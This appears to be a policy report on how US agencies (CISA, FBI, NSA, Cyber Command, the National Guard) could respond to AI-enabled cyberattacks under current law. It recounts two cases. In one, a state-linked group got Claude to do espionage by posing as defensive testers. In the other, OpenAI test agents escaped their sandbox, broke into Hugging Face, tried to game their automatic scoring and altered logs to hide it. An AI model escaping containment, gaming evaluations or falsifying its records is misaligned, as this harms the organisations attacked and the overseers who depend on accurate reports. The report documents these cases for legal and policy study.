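CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office on 1 October 2026. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the office had not released the text and that it was unclear how much CISA had changed the proposal. Mascellino found the rule still listed as pending on 10 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. A rule this expensive normally cannot take effect until at least 60 days after publication, so compulsory reporting is unlikely before February 2027 and could start much later.

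Until CIRCIA's reporting requirements take effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations may have to report to their own regulators or, if publicly traded, to their investors. A major AI-enabled attack in the winter of 2026–27 would therefore probably come too early for CIRCIA to help.

### State duties for frontier developers

Three states have gone further than Congress in requiring reports from model developers, though they concentrate on disasters and loss of control.

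California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

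New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the other two laws but requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

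These laws would cover some events that CIRCIA would miss. In California, a developer must report if its model deceives it to escape its controls, even if no computer system is damaged. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The developer must also report if it loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured as a result.

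The state-law thresholds are very high for ordinary hacking. California's law covers harm from a cyberattack by a frontier model if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. A gang that closely directed a model while it stole records from 200 hospitals would probably not meet that test. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the theft alone would be enough under CIRCIA's proposed rule. New York's definitions largely follow California's.

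The reports go to state officials, so CISA and the FBI might not see them at first. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. A report filed within New York's deadline could be useful during an attack, while California's 15-day deadline is better suited to finding out afterwards what went wrong. In an emergency, federal officials would do better to phone the developer than to wait for a report filed with either state.

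### The 2015 information-sharing law

While reporting under CIRCIA remains voluntary, much of the encouragement for companies to share information comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA, like the agency). The act covers defensive monitoring and allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or a description of a new hacking method, with the government or one another. Companies must first remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

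Unlike CIRCIA, the 2015 law permits model developers to share threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a developer can pass on a genuine indicator even if the Stored Communications Act would otherwise prohibit it. This could cover the part of a conversation that reveals how an attack works, but it would not justify handing over a customer's whole account. The law also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing and from antitrust claims when competitors exchange warnings. Homeland Security's automated system sends the indicators it receives to several other departments, including Defense, of which the NSA is part.

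The law expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had opposed a simple ten-year renewal because he wanted stronger protections for free speech. Congress revived the law in November 2025 but has since extended it only for short periods. The latest extension ends in December 2026.

CIRCIA's protections would survive another lapse because they are in a separate statute, but they cover reports to CISA, not warnings between companies. A developer that found an attacker's agent at work in January could still send CISA a protected report. It would run a greater legal risk if it also warned a rival whose model the same attacker was using.

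## The FBI's investigation and the evidence held by model developers

The FBI leads threat response, and its first task is to find out who carried out the attack. Investigators usually begin with the victim's servers. When the attacker has used a commercial AI model, the model's developer may hold better evidence, including the customer's payment details, the instructions typed and what the model did in response. The developer may also be able to see all the targets, whereas each victim sees only the attack on its own network. The FBI has several ways to get these records, and the quickest depend on the developer's cooperation.

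### What a developer may disclose voluntarily

The Stored Communications Act is the main limit on disclosing customers' records. Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind, and it is still unclear whether the act covers conversations with an AI model. A developer that processes prompts for a customer resembles the data-processing companies the act covers, but one that also trains its models on those prompts may fall outside the act's definition. Customers can sue over a wrongful disclosure, so a cautious developer will probably assume the act applies. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the act also protects foreigners' accounts, so a suspected spy abroad may have the same protection as an American customer.

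Under the act, a developer may give the government a customer's prompts without a legal demand in only a few situations. It may do so if the customer has consented, perhaps by accepting the terms of service, or if it needs to protect its own rights or property. It may also disclose them in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. An attack that is shutting down a hospital's systems would probably qualify, but the theft of a law firm's files would not. Even in an emergency, the developer can refuse an FBI request that isn't backed by a legal demand. Criminals have sent companies fake emergency requests from hacked police email accounts, so a careful developer will first check who is asking.

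The FBI can also send a preservation request, which requires the company to keep a copy of its existing records for 90 days. The bureau doesn't need a judge's approval, and it can extend the period. In a fast attack, agents should probably send this request first, because developers routinely delete old conversations. But the request does not cover future conversations, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their prompts.

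### What the FBI can demand

The table shows the main ways to obtain a customer's records from a developer that the act covers. The speeds are rough estimates, not legal deadlines.

| Method | What it requires | What the FBI gets | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure | The developer's good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury | Any relevant records, including prompts | Minutes to hours, if the developer agrees |
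| Preservation request | A request from the FBI | Nothing yet, but the developer keeps a copy | Same day |
| Grand jury subpoena | Relevance to a criminal investigation; no judge's prior approval | Name, address, login times, network addresses and payment details | Days to weeks |
| Court order | Specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material | Other account records, but normally not prompts | Days |
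| Search warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Prompts, the model's replies and stored files | Hours to days |

In hacking cases the FBI normally obtains subpoenas through a prosecutor and a grand jury, because Congress has given the bureau its own subpoena power only for certain other crimes, such as child exploitation. As written, the Stored Communications Act allows investigators to get some stored content with less than a warrant. But since a 2010 appeals court ruling on email, the Justice Department has generally sought warrants for content, and treating prompts differently would be risky.

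A judge can approve a warrant by telephone and can also forbid the developer to tell the customer. The developer's staff then find the data. Since 2018, American companies have had to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. An attacker who uses a dozen accounts at three developers could still keep agents and prosecutors busy for days.

These methods produce little evidence if the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on rented machines. The developer then has no record of the attack, so the FBI has to seek evidence from the company that rents out the machines, or find the machines itself.

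### Searching computers remotely

Judges can normally approve physical searches only within their own federal district. Since December 2016, a rule of criminal procedure has also let them approve remote searches of computers outside it when a suspect has used technology to hide where a computer is, or when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. The FBI relied on this rule when it deleted web shells from Exchange servers in 2021.

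The warrant must describe what FBI agents will search, and they must make reasonable efforts to notify the owner. It also gives them no authority over computers abroad. If an attacker's AI agents keep moving between short-lived rented machines, the FBI's list of machines to search could be out of date by the time a judge signs the warrant. While an attack is in progress, the victim's consent may be more useful than any court order, because it lets FBI agents examine the victim's machine without a warrant and usually lets them watch the intruder's activity on it as it happens.

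### When the FBI suspects a foreign state

The FBI can run a criminal case and an intelligence investigation into the same intrusion. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), a court that sits in secret can approve surveillance of an account or a search of its stored data. The main requirement is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, whereas an ordinary search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the data will contain evidence of a crime. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days.

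A senior FBI official can also sign a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. The FBI can use the letter to obtain a customer's name, address and length of service from a communications company, but not the customer's prompts. It's unclear whether a model developer counts as such a company. A broader FISA power to demand business records lapsed in 2020, and the narrow version that remains covers businesses such as hotels and car-hire firms.

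Secrecy makes intelligence harder to use. Prosecutors must notify a defendant if they plan to use FISA evidence in court, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep watching a spy because warning victims would reveal what it knows. When the attacker is a foreign state, the FBI still leads threat response, but the Justice Department's national security lawyers and the intelligence agencies play a larger role. The NSA does most of the collection abroad. When the suspect is an ordinary criminal, U.S. attorneys' offices do more of the work, and the Secret Service may also investigate, especially if the crime is financial.

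### Anthropic's account of a state-linked campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that some of its customers had used Claude for espionage. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent. Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations around the world and broken into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

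The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with "authorities", which it did not name. It disclosed the activity publicly about two months after first noticing it.

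Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers complained that Anthropic's report included none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that defenders could have used to look for the same intruders. Others doubted that the model had needed so little supervision. Anthropic also corrected a statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

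Events in 2026 have largely resolved the doubts about what AI agents can do. The complaint about evidence is still valid, because outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of who the attackers were. The FBI could have checked the attribution against the account records and its own intelligence, but it does not appear to have published a finding.

The case also shows that a cooperative developer can do a great deal before the FBI serves any demand. Anthropic could connect about 30 targets because the same customers were attacking all of them. No single victim could have made that connection, and CIRCIA's proposed rule would not have required the many organisations that kept the attackers out to report the attempts.

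### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the Hugging Face break-in the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, picked a target and carried out the whole attack by itself. In the 2025 campaign, people chose the targets.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and run the models in an isolated environment. The models escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They also used accounts at four other online services.

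The dates below come mainly from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, which summarises OpenAI's later technical report.

- **11 to 13 July:** The attack on Hugging Face is at its height. The company detects and stops it.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
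- **19 July:** An internal monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI discovered its agent's role after reading Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Sources also told Reuters that the companies did not speak until 20 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

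Hugging Face had plenty of evidence of what the intruder did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with AI in hours rather than days. But the log could not show which model carried out the attack or what its goal was. OpenAI held that evidence in transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI first told the public that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then read about 1,300 transcripts. According to Forlini, they found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting them. If the FBI had relied on OpenAI's first account, it would have misunderstood what the agents were trying to do.

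Some agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the scoring system. Before relying on the transcripts as evidence, an investigator would therefore have to compare them with records that the agents could not reach, including Hugging Face's.

### What the government knew and did

Hugging Face appears to have told the government first. It said in a post on 16 July that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies, and Fox Business identifies the FBI as one of them. The company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business.

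The White House knew about the incident by 23 July. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quotes an official as saying that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The science office advises on policy and has no power to investigate crimes.

OpenAI's statement and its July updates mention Hugging Face, outside advisers and the makers of the vulnerable software, but no report to an American agency, though the company may have made one privately. In a 10 August letter released by Rep. Casar's office (2026), 29 House members asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or other agencies, and whether it had told CISA about the previously unknown software flaws its models had found. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

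CISA should have heard about the break-in even if it was not a significant incident, because PPD-41 directs whichever agency first learns of any cyber incident to notify the other relevant agencies rapidly. There is no public record of whether the FBI did so, or of any help that CISA gave Hugging Face. The Commerce Department has not said whether its AI testing centre examined the models after the break-in. The clearest public product of CISA's or the Commerce Department's work on the problem is the voluntary guidance on "SI control incidents" that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, about three months after the break-in.

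It is also unclear whether the FBI opened a full investigation, what severity level officials gave the incident, and whether anyone in government has seen the complete transcripts. No charges are publicly known. The bureau often keeps quiet about its cases for good reasons, so its silence is weak evidence that it did nothing.

Private organisations did most of the visible investigating. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its account of what the agents had done. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore left out the following week, when OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible, and everything OpenAI told the government afterwards. A federal investigator with a subpoena would not have had to keep to those dates.

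On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and accused OpenAI of withholding important details, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general also sought information from the company.

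### Whether a crime took place

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its central offences involve "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation, or "intentionally" damaging one. Some provisions punish intruders for damage they caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if they meant to get in.

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, even if its written reasoning sets out a plan to break in. A company can be prosecuted, but prosecutors generally must show that someone acting on its behalf committed the crime with the required state of mind. Just Security explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, though not that the conduct was illegal. On the public evidence, OpenAI's staff meant to run a test in a closed environment and did not know for about a week that the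 agents had entered another company's servers. They may have been careless, but that is not enough to violate the CFAA.

A prosecutor's best argument would probably be deliberate ignorance, meaning that someone at OpenAI believed a break-in was highly likely and took steps to avoid finding out. The prosecutor could point to media reports, cited by Covino and colleagues, that people had warned OpenAI about its training approach, and to the company's admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But missing a warning falls well short of deliberately avoiding the truth. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement does not bind prosecutors, but it would make a jury harder to persuade.

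Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Meta reported a similar problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Each disclosure makes it harder for the next developer to argue that it did not know this could happen. A developer that repeated the same test without fixing the environment would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI was in July, although knowing about the risk would still not be the same as intending the break-in.

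In Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The section cites the CFAA and the laws against identity fraud and wire fraud, and it specifically mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. But an executive order cannot create a crime or lower the standard of intent. The directive should help prosecutors pursue a gang that uses agents to rob a bank, but it changes little for a developer whose agent acts without instructions.

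Civil law is more flexible because a negligence claim does not require intent. Hugging Face could bring one, although it has chosen to work with OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it would examine whether OpenAI's failure to make its products safe had broken consumer protection laws.

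### Witness, victim or suspect

Between 13 and 20 July, the intruder at Hugging Face could have been a foreign intelligence service, a gang or a company's test, and the FBI was the right agency to call in each case. Delangue later said the agent's sophistication had made Hugging Face suspect a leading AI developer, but a state using a stolen or downloaded model would also have been a reasonable suspect. At that stage, the FBI could have looked for a foreign connection and asked the NSA what it knew.

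Once OpenAI identified the agents as its own, the reasons for treating the case as espionage no longer applied. A runaway AI agent is not an "agent of a foreign power", so FISA provides no basis for surveillance, and Cyber Command has no adversary to disrupt. The FBI still leads threat response, but the urgent jobs are to stop the agents, find everyone they reached and fix the flaws they used. Only the developer can reliably stop the agents, and the other two jobs are largely asset response, which CISA leads.

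A developer is a witness when a customer misuses its model, as in the 2025 espionage case, and a victim when an outsider breaks into its systems. OpenAI was a witness because it held the transcripts, arguably a victim because the agents had broken through its internal defences, and a possible suspect because its staff had started the test and lowered the safeguards.

The FBI has more legal power to obtain evidence from a company when the company's own tests are under investigation. The Stored Communications Act protects customers' communications, so it would not stop OpenAI from volunteering records of its own tests, and a grand jury could subpoena them. A company cannot withhold its records by invoking the right against self-incrimination, but its employees can refuse to answer questions on that ground. Much of what the company's lawyers learn in an internal inquiry is also confidential.

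Pressing that advantage could slow the response. Engineers who would otherwise explain their systems to the FBI right away may wait for lawyers before talking if they think they are under investigation. Prosecutors can reduce the problem by promising not to use certain statements, and the Justice Department's policies reward companies that promptly report their own wrongdoing. But officials would have to make such offers within hours, probably before they understood what had happened.

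No federal board investigates AI incidents the way one investigates plane crashes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Congress has not decided what counts as an AI incident, which body should investigate one or how long the investigation should take. The administration's framework for testing advanced models before release also lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly. Covino and colleagues want standard rules on what developers must report about models they use internally, to whom and by when. They also propose lasting identifiers for AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure. With these, Hugging Face could have learned in minutes whose agents it was fighting, unless the agents had found a way to remove the identifiers.

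## What the NSA and Cyber Command may do at home and abroad

An FBI warrant has no force over a computer abroad, where many attackers work. The Defense Department can act there through the NSA, which can spy on an attacker's machines, and Cyber Command, which can disable them. Both have much less freedom inside the United States. The NSA generally needs a court order or consent, and Cyber Command helps civilian victims mainly when another agency asks. AI-enabled attacks strain this arrangement because an attacker abroad can rent both the model and the computers it runs on from American companies.

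### Foreign signals intelligence

Most of the NSA's work abroad rests on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in December 1981. Under the order, the agency collects signals intelligence, meaning information from intercepted communications and foreign computers, without having to ask a court to approve each foreign target. If a foreign service ran its AI agents from servers in its own country, the NSA could enter those servers, copy the operators' instructions and learn which American networks they planned to attack next.

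The order protects "United States persons", which include American companies as well as citizens and permanent residents. A model developer incorporated in the United States is therefore a US person, and the NSA may not treat it as an ordinary foreign target, even overseas. The agency may target an American abroad only if the Attorney General finds probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress also required a court order, but that requirement expired in June 2026.

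The NSA also incidentally collects Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners. Rules approved by the Attorney General limit how long the agency may keep those messages and with whom it may share information about them. It can generally still pass on a warning that hackers have entered an American company's network.

### Section 702 and its uncertain future

Much foreign traffic passes through American companies' servers, and collecting it there falls under FISA. Section 702, added to the act in 2008, let the government seek a court's approval once a year for a whole programme of surveillance.

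The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how surveillance under Section 702 worked. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court checked the rules and could approve them for up to a year. Officials could then direct American communications providers to help collect a target's messages. Every target had to be a foreigner whom officials reasonably believed to be outside the United States.

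This procedure suits the response to a fast attack because analysts can add a newly discovered hacker's account under an existing certification without returning to court. It probably also covers accounts with model developers, because in 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. No public ruling appears to have applied that definition to a developer.

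Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it. Collection has continued because the court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the 2008 law keeps existing orders in effect until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Until then, providers that have received directives must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. It is less clear whether officials could now serve a directive on a developer that had not received one before June.

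If Congress does nothing, after March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A gang that hacks only for money would usually not meet that test, however much damage it did, so the FBI would have to rely on criminal warrants for its American accounts. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. An order could direct more collection abroad, but it could not repeal FISA's rules for surveillance inside the United States.

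General Joshua M. Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, strongly supports renewing Section 702. In his statement for a Senate hearing in April, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he called it one of Cyber Command's primary sources for countering threats such as ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, and saw no substitute for its speed and reliability. Outsiders cannot check that assessment because the successes are mostly classified, but the speed advantage follows from the procedure itself.

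*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress in November to restore the law. According to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026), supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority could rewrite it. That plan was still unsettled on 18 November. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. Courts have disagreed about whether the Constitution already requires one. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court's 2019 opinion and a trial judge's December 2024 ruling support the critics, while the surveillance court has rejected their argument.

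The outcome could affect how quickly victims hear about an attack. To find out which American companies a hacking group has reached, an analyst may search the data for company names or network addresses. Having to get a warrant for each search would delay warnings when hundreds of companies are at risk. Congress could avoid much of that delay by exempting searches for malicious code and searches a victim has agreed to, as some earlier proposals did.

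### What the NSA may not collect at home

The NSA cannot watch American networks for intruders on its own initiative. Under Section 702, it may not target anyone inside the country, including foreigners, or target someone abroad as a pretext for reading an American's messages. It also may not deliberately collect a message if it knows the sender and all recipients are in the United States.

Foreign hackers take advantage of these limits by renting American servers. In March 2021, after the SolarWinds break-ins, General Paul Nakasone, who then headed both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators that the government could not see everything that foreign hackers did on domestic networks. The FBI can look at those networks, but it needs legal process or the owner's consent, and getting either takes time.

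The NSA can still help at home if someone else supplies the evidence. A victim may share its logs, or the FBI may pass on malicious software it lawfully obtained. Executive Order 12333 also allows intelligence agencies to lend equipment, technical knowledge and experts to other federal departments, with their lawyers' approval. The NSA may therefore tell the FBI which foreign service used a piece of code, or help CISA write a warning about it.

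Defence contractors can get more direct help from the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Its services are free and voluntary, and include scans for exposed flaws and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites.

### National security systems

The NSA has authority to issue orders for the government's national security systems. President Trump revised that authority on 12 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), which replaced policies from 1990 and 2022.

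The memorandum makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems. The director may issue an emergency directive to any agency head when a suspected threat or flaw seriously endangers the systems, or when intelligence shows that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack. The agency must take whatever lawful action the directive requires, such as disconnecting a program. A directive can also cover a system that a company runs for an agency, so National Law Review (2026) advises contractors that the new framework applies to them.

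The director already had this emergency power under the 2022 policy. The larger change is that the Committee on National Security Systems now issues the standing rules. A National Security Council staff member chairs the committee, and the NSA's director is one of its four members, alongside the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the White House budget office. Under the text published by the White House, the NSA must withdraw its own standing directives once the committee has decided which requirements to keep. The NSA still has considerable influence because it supplies the committee's permanent staff and technical advice.

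NSPM-12 also sets a timetable for new incident-reporting rules. If the NSA and the committee used all the time allowed, agencies would have until about 9 December to implement them. Civilian agencies may therefore still have been changing their procedures during the autumn's attacks.

These powers affect a model developer only through its government work. If it runs a model on a classified network for the State Department, an NSA directive could require the department to change how that system operates or switch it off. The directive would not apply to the same model on the developer's public website. The NSA's director cannot use NSPM-12 to demand the developer's training records or delay its next release, since the memorandum provides for directives and information requests to agencies.

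### Cyber Command's authority abroad

Cyber Command acts mainly under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the body of law on the armed forces. 10 U.S.C. 394 requires the Secretary of Defense to prepare the military for operations in cyberspace and to carry them out "when appropriately authorized". These operations may defend the country and its allies, including against a foreign power's malicious activity, and may take place outside of war. Congress has since added more specific provisions, which appear as notes in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*.

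| Provision | Target | What must happen first | Where the military may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 394, passed in 2015 and expanded in 2018 | Threats to the United States and its allies, including foreign powers | Appropriate authorisation | Not specified |
| 2018 provision on four countries | Russia, China, North Korea and Iran | The president or the Secretary of Defense finds an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the government or people | Foreign cyberspace |
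| 2022 provision on critical infrastructure | Any foreign power | The president finds such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure | Foreign cyberspace |
| 2023 provision on organised crime | Mexican criminal organisations whose smuggling or other illegal activities cross the southern border | Coordination with other agencies, and consultation with Mexico as appropriate | Not specified |

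Several hundred intrusions by a state's AI agents in a weekend could well count as a "campaign", though one devastating break-in might not. The distinction may matter little in practice, because the 2018 provision does not limit the secretary's other authority, and Cyber Command could probably rely on 10 U.S.C. 394 to respond to a single attack. The later provisions mainly give a president clearer political and legal support from Congress.

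The same section classifies secret cyber operations as "traditional military activity". Without that label, lawyers might treat some of them as covert action, which requires a written finding by the president and notice to the intelligence committees. Watford (2023) argues in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* that the old division between military activity and intelligence collection no longer fits cyberspace, where the two are hard to tell apart. For example, the access that lets the NSA read an attacker's instructions to an AI agent may also let Cyber Command delete the agent.

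### Approval and notice to Congress

NSPM-13, a classified 2018 memorandum on approving cyber operations, allowed the Defense Department and Cyber Command to start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The Biden administration later reviewed the policy. The current rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly Cyber Command could respond to an attack that lasts only hours.

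Congress mostly learns about military cyber operations after they happen. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. An operation is sensitive if it targets a foreign country or terrorist organisation outside publicly acknowledged hostilities and carries at least a medium risk of an outcome such as harm to bystanders' systems, political retaliation, unwanted detection or the loss of an intelligence source. The secretary may also treat a lower-risk operation against a foreign country or terrorist organisation as sensitive.

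An operation against an ordinary criminal gang falls outside that definition unless the gang acts as a state's proxy. A separate rule requires notice within 48 hours of using an approved cyber weapon, whoever the target is. The secretary must also brief the committees every quarter and report each year on named operations that had cyber effects.

When the president delegates authority for cyber operations to the secretary, the armed services committees must be notified within 15 days. The secretary must later tell them which countries an approved plan covers. These notices let Congress object, cut funding or change the law, but Congress does not get a vote before an operation begins.

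### Criminals abroad

Cyber Command has sometimes acted against criminals. In 2020 it reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers that ransomware gangs used. Rudd says its usual role against ransomware and cryptocurrency theft is to help the FBI, the Treasury and others.

On 12 August 2026 President Trump created a civilian alternative. Federal law enforcement is to use cyber tools against criminal organisations abroad, with help from private companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Officials from the Justice Department and Homeland Security direct the programme. The law firm Wiley explains in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) that these officials must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company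 acts. Companies must post a $1 million bond and warn the government if an operation might kill someone or amount to an armed attack.

Wiley compares this process to NSPM-13, but civilians run it and its targets are criminals. A gang using AI agents against American hospitals could therefore face a contractor working for the Justice Department, while Cyber Command dealt with a foreign state doing the same thing. If officials could not yet tell whether a gang or a state was responsible, the contractor and Cyber Command might both be interested in the same server. The memorandum requires civilian officials to coordinate with the military and intelligence agencies to avoid conflicting operations, but the workflow is in a classified annex. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warned that the programme's success or failure would depend on the missing details. Officials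 had until about 11 October to write the procedures, and no operation under them appears to have become public.

### How military help reaches a civilian victim

A hospital or power company would ask CISA or the FBI for help, since it cannot call in Cyber Command directly. Those two agencies lead the civilian response under PPD-41. If they lacked the people or skills, either one could send the Defense Department a formal request for assistance.

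The department then considers whether the help would be legal and appropriate, what it would cost, how risky it would be, whether it might involve force, and how much it would reduce the military's readiness for other work. The Secretary of Defense, or an official acting for the secretary, decides. The president can also order the department to help. The agency that asked for help normally pays. Like CISA's specialists, the military's need the victim's permission to work on its network.

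Civilian officials can set a military cyber team's goals but cannot command it. The team answers to its own commanders, and through them to the secretary of defense and the president. Northern Command usually directs military help inside the continental United States, for example after a hurricane, but Cyber Command has the cyber specialists. In 2016, federal auditors found that Pentagon documents were inconsistent about which of the two would lead military support after a cyberattack.

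The question was still open in June 2026. Colonel Adolph Rodriguez, who works on critical infrastructure at Cyber Command's Cyber Defense Command, was designing a joint task force to answer it. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command drafting plan to defend critical infrastructure* (2026), Rodriguez said the most important thing was to know "who's in control, who's executing" and how the agencies' authorities fit together. He proposes combining Northern Command's domestic authority with Cyber Command's and rehearsing the plan regularly. That would save time in an emergency, but it would not give soldiers any new right to enter a private network.

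### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed services to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly permits it. Related rules bar military personnel from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests, but allow them to give police technical advice, lend equipment and share information they come across in their normal work.

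A Cyber Command team could therefore help a willing water company find and remove an intruder, because it would be protecting a system rather than enforcing a law. It could not search a suspect's computer in Ohio for evidence. It also could not safely carry out an operation like the FBI's 2021 deletion of web shells from private servers, which depended on a search warrant. Military specialists might help design such an operation, but the FBI would have to run it.

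The Posse Comitatus Act applies to law enforcement, so government lawyers might argue that it does not prevent the military from repelling a foreign armed attack. If another state's AI agents were causing deaths by disabling hospitals, a president might rely on the constitutional power to defend the country and order Cyber Command to act on American servers. No court appears to have ruled on such a case. The operation might also violate the server owners' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

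The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the Coast Guard, because it belongs to Homeland Security in peacetime and can enforce the law. Rudd notes that its cyber force is also a component of Cyber Command. In an attack on a port, the Coast Guard may be the quickest link between civilian responders and the military.

### What the National Guard can do instead

Governors can also get help from the National Guard, the part-time military force that each state shares with the federal government. What its members may do depends on who has called them up.

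- **State active duty:** The governor commands, the state pays, and state law sets the limits.
- **Federally funded state duty:** The governor still commands, but the federal government pays and must approve the mission.
- **Federal service:** The president commands, and the Posse Comitatus Act applies as it does to regular troops.

The act does not apply while a governor commands the Guard. A governor can send a Guard team without waiting for the Pentagon, as Minnesota's did in July 2025 after a cyberattack on St Paul. Guard members may already know the local utilities and their staff, which helps when a victim must decide quickly whom to let into its systems. They still need the owner's consent, and some states make it easier for the Guard to help a public body than a private company.

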